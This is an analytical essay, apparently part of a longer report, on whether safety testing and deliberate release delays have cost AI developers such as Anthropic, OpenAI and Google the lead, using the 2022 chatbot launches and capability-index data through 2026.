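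Companies choose which reason for a delay to announce. Blaming a regulator may help a company that wants looser rules, so GovAI's 56 cases should be treated with caution because they had to come from public sources. Companies have less reason to announce that a model is weak, and the public learned about Behemoth's delay from a newspaper rather than from Meta. Published reasons therefore probably understate how often models are late because they are not good enough. Developers could correct this by giving an auditor their target dates and weekly lists of unfinished work, to be published once the information is too old for rivals to use.

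## Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before ChatGPT in 2022

In 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had working chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the other two, which had held theirs back, spent the following months trying to catch up. Both have since given safety as a reason for waiting. This is the best-known case of careful developers losing first place, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company lost a lead by waiting.

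### Why Anthropic held back Claude

Accounts differ on when Anthropic finished training the first Claude. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version in the spring of 2022. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time magazine, puts the end of training in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Both may be right, since Anthropic could have kept training the model after the first version. Either way, Anthropic had a capable chatbot three to nine months before OpenAI released one.

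Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, three to four months after ChatGPT, but only for selected users. The general public got access with Claude 2 on 11 July, 223 days after ChatGPT.

Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune to Anthropic, which then had about 50 staff. Amodei held off to continue internal safety testing and to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. The race began anyway, and Perrigo estimates that the choice "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars", but shows no calculation. Amodei told the magazine he suspected it was the right thing to do, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

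In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, he called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". He also thought the decision had probably given the world a few more months before the race started.

Anthropic therefore had two reasons to wait: to finish safety testing and to avoid starting a race. Only the first is a delay caused by testing, because a company that doesn't want to start a race has to wait until someone else launches, however fast it tests.

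Most of the evidence suggests that Anthropic held Claude back because it worried about starting a race, rather than because safety tests were unfinished. In March 2023 Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In 2026 Amodei said that once another company had launched, "the arms race has kicked off", so Anthropic could release its model too. ChatGPT's launch removed the worry about starting a race but had no effect on whether Claude's safety tests were complete. In its 2023 account, Anthropic didn't mention any test that Claude had failed or still had to pass. It said it had used Claude for safety research, which is different from checking whether a product is fit to launch.

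Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 partly because of worries about the model itself. Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, wrote after several weeks inside the company that it never released that version because employees feared how people might misuse it. Claude 2 also took months to launch, partly because Anthropic's testers kept finding new ways it could be dangerous.

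Money may have influenced when Anthropic first gave outsiders access to Claude. A commenter in *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, an online forum discussion, recalled that limited access began about two months after Anthropic's biggest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt. FTX failed in November 2022, so access would have begun around January 2023, though this relies on one person's memory.

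### Google's caution with LaMDA

Google chief executive Sundar Pichai has said that the company in effect conceived ChatGPT as a product when it built its chatbot LaMDA, according to PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI, search latency and Google's $180bn bet*. Google showed a public version of LaMDA in 2022 under the name AI Test Kitchen. Pichai recalled that the internal version was "a lot more toxic", and that years of measuring search quality had given Google a higher bar for releasing products.

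Pichai has explained the decision in different ways. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) gives the reasons as safety and poor reliability. In October 2025 he put more weight on Google's reputation, saying the chatbot had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product", as quoted in NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too*. The Bridge Chronicle's *Sundar Pichai Confirms Google Was Developing ChatGPT-Style AI* likewise reports that he cited the company's larger reputational risk.

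Google faced that risk in February 2023, when it showed a video of its new chatbot, Bard, making a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in its parent company fell sharply, Fortune (2023) reports. ChatGPT also made mistakes, yet it had gained more than 30 million users in two months.

Google's search business is another possible explanation. Google earns much of its money from advertisements beside search results, so it had a reason not to rush out a product that answers questions directly. This explanation is inferred from Google's interests, but Pichai himself said search mattered because it set the standard of quality.

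Google's safety reviews took time. After ChatGPT appeared, the company declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing possible harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), which cites The New York Times. Google would have had little reason to propose this if the reviews weren't slowing it down. This is more direct evidence of delay from safety review than anything in the accounts of Anthropic's decision, but it doesn't show that LaMDA was waiting for a review to finish.

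Google launched Bard in March 2023, according to the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. As the February demonstration suggests, Google probably had not solved its chatbot's problems in the four months or less since ChatGPT's launch, but ChatGPT had given it more to lose by waiting. Concern for its reputation therefore seems to explain more of Google's delay than unfinished safety work does, although the two overlap because a toxic chatbot would have been both harmful and embarrassing.

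Pichai also said that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" anyway. If so, Bard arrived roughly on schedule, and less caution would have gained Google a few months at most. ITC.ua's *Google almost launched its own ChatGPT before OpenAI* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who worked on LaMDA and now runs Microsoft's AI division, supports the view that Google was close. But Pichai has an interest in making Google look close behind, and Google probably wouldn't have declared a code red if it had been on schedule.

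### Why OpenAI launched in November

OpenAI had not planned to release ChatGPT in 2022. According to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times, the company had already trained GPT-4 and was preparing to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks using the older GPT-3.5, and ChatGPT came out 13 days later. Some executives had feared that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4. They also thought that feedback on the old model would help them improve the new one.

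Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and Altman then ordered staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible, according to a Reuters report that Inside Retail carried in June 2026. The report cites four people familiar with the matter, one of whom recalled, "We got to ship this in two weeks." OpenAI had earlier considered launching its assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

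If that is right, Claude helped to start the race even though Anthropic had not released it. The rumours brought ChatGPT forward by three to four months, so Amodei gained the world less time than he had hoped.

Reuters' sources spoke more than three years after the events, while the two companies were feuding in public. Claims on internet forums that OpenAI staff had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude remain unverified. The general fear of being beaten is better established, because The New York Times reported it within about three months of the launch.

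OpenAI's leaders had other reasons too. Techyes (2024) reports that some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for a more polished product, and that co-founder John Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release. He and Altman wanted to make AI available to people quickly. Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that he saw the launch as a way to test the company's servers and software under real use before GPT-4 arrived.

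OpenAI was far from sure that ChatGPT was worth releasing. According to OODA Loop, its executives spent an entire meeting on the question, partly because the company had few chips to spare. About 200 people had tested the chatbot before launch, but OpenAI had to pay them to use it. In a press account quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT had a million within five days. Many employees, including some in safety roles, had not noticed the launch.

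OpenAI was doing lengthy safety work on GPT-4 at the time and still came first, because an older model was good enough to release. A developer can delay its best model for a long time and still come first if customers will be happy with the previous one.

### Whether Claude could have come first

Amodei assumes that Anthropic could have launched in 2022. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an automatic summary of an interview with co-founder Tom Brown, casts doubt on this. It describes the Claude of mid-2022 as a bot for the workplace messaging service Slack, and says Anthropic held it back because the company was unsure how it would affect society and had underdeveloped systems for serving users. An automatic summary is weak evidence, but other accounts fit it. Roose found that in the summer of 2023 Anthropic was still worried that new users would overwhelm its servers, while its engineers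 were finishing a ChatGPT-style interface. By then the company had 160 employees, about three times as many as when it held back the first Claude.

OpenAI struggled even with around 375 employees and Microsoft's backing. Brockman said that every system that could break did, and that even the login page became a bottleneck.

The time Anthropic took to launch Claude after ChatGPT came out gives a rough idea of how long an earlier launch would have taken. Anthropic no longer had to worry about starting a race, but it still needed another 91 to 121 days. If it had begun preparing to launch at the end of August 2022, roughly when Perrigo says training ended, and taken as long, Claude would have come out between late November and late December, about when ChatGPT did or a few weeks later. If it had begun in the spring, Claude would have come out between the end of May and the end of September,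 two to six months before ChatGPT.

Anthropic might have released Claude sooner if it had hurried, and safety tests may have taken up some of the time. If limited access did begin in January 2023, the company needed only one or two months to prepare it. Even if that work had started at the end of August, Claude would have come out before ChatGPT or at about the same time. Anthropic could also have opened a small preview with a waiting list. OpenAI's success with a rough product suggests that Claude did not have to be polished.

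However, OpenAI might have responded quickly. It launched ChatGPT 13 days after hearing a rumour, and a real product from Anthropic would have been more alarming. OpenAI's chatbot was probably less ready in the summer than in November, so a response might have taken longer than 13 days, but Anthropic's lead could still have been only weeks.

Being first with a chatbot was also not enough to make it popular. Meta released BlenderBot months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. Meta took down another project, Galactica, after three days. OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no attention.

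These failures also count against the idea that Anthropic was too small to succeed. Meta's chatbot failed even though the company was famous, and ChatGPT spread without a marketing campaign. A free Claude of similar quality might have spread the same way. Paying to run it would have been harder, since ChatGPT's computing probably cost millions of dollars a week. FTX's investment of more than $500 million in Anthropic could have covered such a bill for a while, but Anthropic needed that money to train its next models.

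Anthropic probably could have released some version of Claude before ChatGPT, most likely to a limited number of users. It is much less certain that this release would have drawn the public attention that ChatGPT did.

### Whether the loss lasted

Amodei's regret looks justified with respect to the consumer market, where OpenAI kept its lead. By September 2026 ChatGPT had about a billion users, and Brockman estimated that perhaps a third of Americans used it every week.

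By some measures, Anthropic had the most capable model available to the public when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, 15 months after ChatGPT. Commercial success took longer. Reuters says Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, until a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, reversed their positions in late 2025.

By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic counts as revenue everything its customers pay, including the share it later passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, and OpenAI has told investors that this inflates the total by billions of dollars. OpenAI was still worried enough to put more resources into its own programming tool and selling to businesses.

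Being first may even have hurt OpenAI. The Stratechery interviewer suggested to Brockman that ChatGPT's huge consumer audience had used up chips and distracted OpenAI from business customers. Brockman defended the audience as an investment but accepted there was some truth in the charge that OpenAI had been late to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for the user.

Anthropic also gained from waiting. Perrigo writes that many people in the AI safety community took the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim, and Roose thought that its concern with safety had strengthened its influence with regulators. Neither benefit can be given a dollar value to compare with the billions in Perrigo's estimate. Anthropic might have been further ahead in 2026 if it had launched first, or it might have spent those years running a consumer chatbot and never built Claude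 Code.

### How much one case can prove

Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In his view, the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly. The events of 2022 fit this view well. Anthropic and Google had working chatbots but held them back, while OpenAI released a model its own staff thought outdated and still has the largest consumer audience. OpenAI went ahead partly because it feared that a less patient company would release a chatbot first.

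The case is much weaker evidence about testing. What is known of Anthropic's motives suggests that it was waiting mainly for another company to start the race, and a company with that policy would launch second however short its tests were. Few developers have such a policy, and when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in 2026, its reason was the model's hacking ability. Google's wish for faster reviews is better evidence that checking for harm took time, but concern for its reputation is a more likely reason for its delay.

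The stakes in 2022 were also unusual because nobody yet had a popular chatbot, so the first company to succeed could attract tens of millions of people who had never used one. Today, a company releasing a new model usually has customers who can keep using its previous model during a safety delay, which might last a few weeks.

People also remember this case because ChatGPT succeeded. If it had flopped as BlenderBot did, Anthropic would have lost little by waiting, and few people would cite the case.

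## Whether delays since 2023 were long enough to change who led

A safety delay moves a developer out of first place only if it lasts longer than the developer's lead. Since March 2023, those leads have ranged from about two weeks to almost a year. A month's delay could therefore have changed who came first with some models but not others.

### Leads over open-weight and Chinese models

Most of the estimates below use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index first appeared, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

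Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag of open-weight models for Epoch AI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and closed developers don't always release their best models.

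Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, according to Epoch AI, which treated scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Newer estimates of the gap are mostly shorter. NDTV reported that the UK AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* then put the gap at a couple of weeks, but Raschka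 calculates 95 days for the same model.

The safety delays of 2026 were shorter than most of these leads. They also affected one company at a time, so a long delay at OpenAI would not have put a Chinese company in the lead if Anthropic had kept releasing models. The longest estimate of GPT-6 Astra's delay is 49 days. If every American developer had released its models that much later, the 93-day lead would have shrunk to 44 days.

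### Time in first place since GPT-4

American companies are much closer to each other. Epoch AI has published the scores and release dates of leading models up to August 2026, with separate lists for reasoning models and other models. Combining the lists gives ten periods in which one company had the top score.

| Took first place | Company | Model | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
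| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | At least 84, to 1 September |

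OpenAI led for about 80% of this time, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. The nine completed periods in the lead lasted a median of 84 days. A new model took the top score more often, after a median of 49 days, because OpenAI often beat its own record.

Some of these changes of leader are uncertain. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.32 points more than GPT-4, far less than the margin of error. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds new results. Its data from December 2025 put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro, which would have kept Google in first place for longer. In its May 2026 scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro would give Google another two weeks in first place, from 19 February to 5 March 2026.

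A model's lead is the time until another company released one that scored at least as high. GPT-5, for example, led for 103 days, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The median lead for the 17 record-setting models before Fable 5 was 96 days. These leads already reflect any delays that occurred, so they show how much longer each developer could have waited and still been the first to reach its score.

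| Extra delay | Models that another company would have beaten to the same score |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 of 17 |
| 25 days | 2 of 17 |
| 35 days | 2 of 17 |
| 49 days | 6 of 17 |
| 195 days | 15 of 17 |

The EU's 20-business-day standard would have added at most 25 days to the launch of Claude Opus 4.6. The same extra delay would have changed who led only in the cases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. A seven-week delay, which repairs can require, would have done so about a third of the time.

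A late release can also keep a runner-up from taking the lead, but some runners-up came out too late for testing to explain it. Claude Opus 4.5 had almost exactly the same score as GPT-5 and came out 109 days later. Claude Opus 4.6 scored just below GPT-5.2 Pro and came out 56 days after it. Government testers had each model for at most eight days. Anthropic may have spent more time on its own tests and on fixes, but to change who led, that work would have had to delay Opus 4.5 by more than three months and Opus 4.6 by almost two.

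### GPT-4's year in front

Even if safety work accounted for all of the 195 to 225 days between the end of GPT-4's pre-training and its release, OpenAI still led for 352 days after the release. The first rival to pass GPT-4 was Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI dates to 29 February 2024, although Anthropic launched it in March. Claude 3 Opus scored only slightly higher than GPT-4, so a more cautious date is 20 June 2024, 464 days after GPT-4's release, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4 by almost four points.

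GPT-4 therefore passes the test easily, but OpenAI still lost months of sales and customer feedback by waiting, and the delay could have held back later models. OpenAI retook first place with GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April 2024, 40 days after Claude 3 Opus. If GPT-4's delay set GPT-4 Turbo back by at least that long, it gave Anthropic its first period in the lead, a year after GPT-4's launch. There is no evidence that this happened, but counting the days until the first rival model would not reveal it.

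The calculation also assumes that rivals would have released their models on the same dates if GPT-4 had come out sooner, but they might have hurried. Google declared its "code red" because of ChatGPT, and an earlier GPT-4 could have alarmed it in the same way.

Few developers could now wait as long as OpenAI did without losing the lead. GPT-4's lead was by far the longest of the 17. A further delay of 195 days would have let another company reach the same score first in every case except GPT-4 and o3.

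### The models held back in 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not make a model of that class generally available until 9 June, when it released Fable 5. OpenAI had the best generally available model throughout those 63 days, first with GPT-5.4 Pro and then, from 23 April, with GPT-5.5 Pro.

Mythos Preview has no score in Epoch AI's data, so it is uncertain whether it would have led. Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* describes as an update to it, scored 3.9 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro and 0.8 more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Mythos Preview was therefore probably better than GPT-5.4 Pro and may have been slightly worse than GPT-5.5 Pro. If so, a general release on 7 April would have put Anthropic first for 16 days. If Mythos Preview was better than both, Anthropic would have led for the full 63 days.

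This is the strongest case since 2023 of a safety decision changing who led. It has little to do with the length of tests, because Anthropic held the model back because of its capabilities. Anthropic might also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone in April, which would have limited what it gained from a general release.

Anthropic then lost first place among models that customers could use, for a different reason. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 reached the top of Epoch AI's ranking while the US government's order kept anyone from using it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led the available models again for the 19 days until Fable 5 returned.

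The race was even closer in September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general release between three and ten days later. The two models tied for first place with 53 points on the index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. If safety work delayed Astra's general release by more than ten days, OpenAI would have reached that score first without the delay. A delay of as few as four days might have been enough to change the order.

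The two-week pause in reinforcement learning could have been enough on its own to change who led. If OpenAI lost the full 49 days, it could have launched Astra on 24 July, 39 days before Fable 5.1. If Astra needed those weeks for training and product work anyway, the safety work didn't delay its launch. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals', which is consistent with a real delay but doesn't show what caused it.

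OpenAI's next hold probably mattered less, because Anthropic already had a good claim to first place. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on several important tests at a lower price, though Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the two models as level on most work.

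In the 50 days before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic strengthened its claim to the lead by releasing Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Astra followed eight days later, but Raschka still ranked Fable 5.2 first on 3 December. Google was not leading on that date either, though it could have led briefly during the autumn.

OpenAI led on some tests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, at 5% of the cost, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Fable's score excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

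GPT-6.1 Astra has no published scores, so it is unclear whether it was good enough to lead. If it was, an October launch would have put OpenAI in front for 9 to 39 days, until Fable 5.2 launched. OpenAI would probably have lost the lead then, since even Astra's successor did not pass Fable 5.2 on Raschka's index.

A delay of about three weeks probably did not keep OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, from ranking first among open-weight models. It scored 140.7, below the 142.0 of a DeepSeek model from May, so it would have ranked second on its planned release date, although that gap is within the margin of error. It ranked third when it came out because Alibaba had released a Qwen model on 25 July that scored 144.8.

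### First to train, announce or release

Which company was first depends on the milestone. As far as public dates show, Anthropic was the first to have a Mythos-class model, since its staff were using one widely by 24 February 2026. It was also the first to announce such a model and to give selected organisations access, both in April. But if GPT-5.5 Pro was as good as Mythos Preview, OpenAI was the first to offer that level of ability to any customer.

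The general release date matters most for sales, but the training date matters most when a model's main value is inside the company, for research or for building the next model. A commenter in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online discussion, argued that release dates understate Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers, because Anthropic had Mythos internally in February while Chinese companies probably release models soon after finishing them.

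OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. Google took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March and held it for 16 days, until o3 came out. If OpenAI had released o3 by 31 March, Google would not have led that spring.

METR's work on o3 lasted at least 15 days, almost exactly as long as Google led. Testing may not have been the reason for Google's lead, because METR's tests could have run alongside other work. OpenAI was also still developing the model after December, so the version it announced was not necessarily ready for customers.

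The top-ranked model available to a customer also depends on where they live. GovAI found that EU users waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app, but OpenAI took first place from the model after only 40 days.

### Faster releases, slower research and rivals' responses

A delay of a few weeks may matter more now because AI is improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. At the faster rate, a 30-day delay equals about 1.2 points of progress instead of 0.5. Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by less than 1.2 points.

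Models can also be overtaken within weeks. Opus 5.5 came out 21 days after Fable 5.1, so a three-week delay to Fable 5.1 would have made it redundant for many customers at launch. However, both models were Anthropic's.

Leads over other companies have not become shorter. The median lead was 78 days for the eight record-setting models up to March 2025 and 103 days for the nine from April 2025 to April 2026. These figures come from few models, and most of the later ones are OpenAI's, so they don't prove that leads have grown. They suggest that a delay of a given length is no more likely to make a company lose first place than it was before. The same delay now leaves customers with a model that is further below the best one available, but it doesn't leave them with that model for any longer.

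A second objection is that delaying one model may also delay later ones. Developers use their own models for programming and research, so security rules that keep a new model from staff can slow work on its successor. Suppose the new model would make research k times as fast, and the company keeps it from staff for T days. The company loses (k − 1)T days' worth of work at the old speed, which takes T(1 − 1/k) days to make up at the new speed. A two-week restriction would therefore make the next model a week late if k = 2, and a little over two days late if k = 1.2.

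AI has probably sped up model development by less than a factor of two so far. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of its development pace because of AI, and that outside tests gave similar results. On that evidence, restricting staff use of a new model for two weeks would delay the next model by less than a week. That delay will grow if models become more useful for research.

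Stopping training, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, slows research more than restricting staff access to a model, because no training happens on those days. Delaying only the public release speeds research up, because staff can keep using the model and the company can use the chips that would have served customers for other work. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview throughout the months when most customers did not.

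A developer that delayed a launch would fall less far behind if its rivals slowed down in response. There is some sign that Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow down. Anthropic presented Opus 5.5 as its first release since it had called for "pacing the frontier", and Altman had talked to OpenAI staff about a coordinated pause. But neither company visibly waited for the other in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 while OpenAI was working on delayed models of its own.

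Companies have also sped up their own launches in response to a rival's strong release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as a "code red" response to Google's Gemini, according to 9to5Mac, and took first place back from Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days. A company that delays its best model gives rivals less reason to speed up, which may offset part of the delay, though nobody has measured how much.

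Release dates would not reveal every slowdown. Anthropic might have launched Fable 5.2 even earlier if OpenAI had not held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also gave METR (2026) access to Opus 5.5 for 10 working days, compared with the three that the UK institute had with Opus 4.6 in February. The comparison is rough because the testers differ, but Anthropic evidently fit in two weeks of outside testing and still released Opus 5.5 three weeks after its previous flagship.
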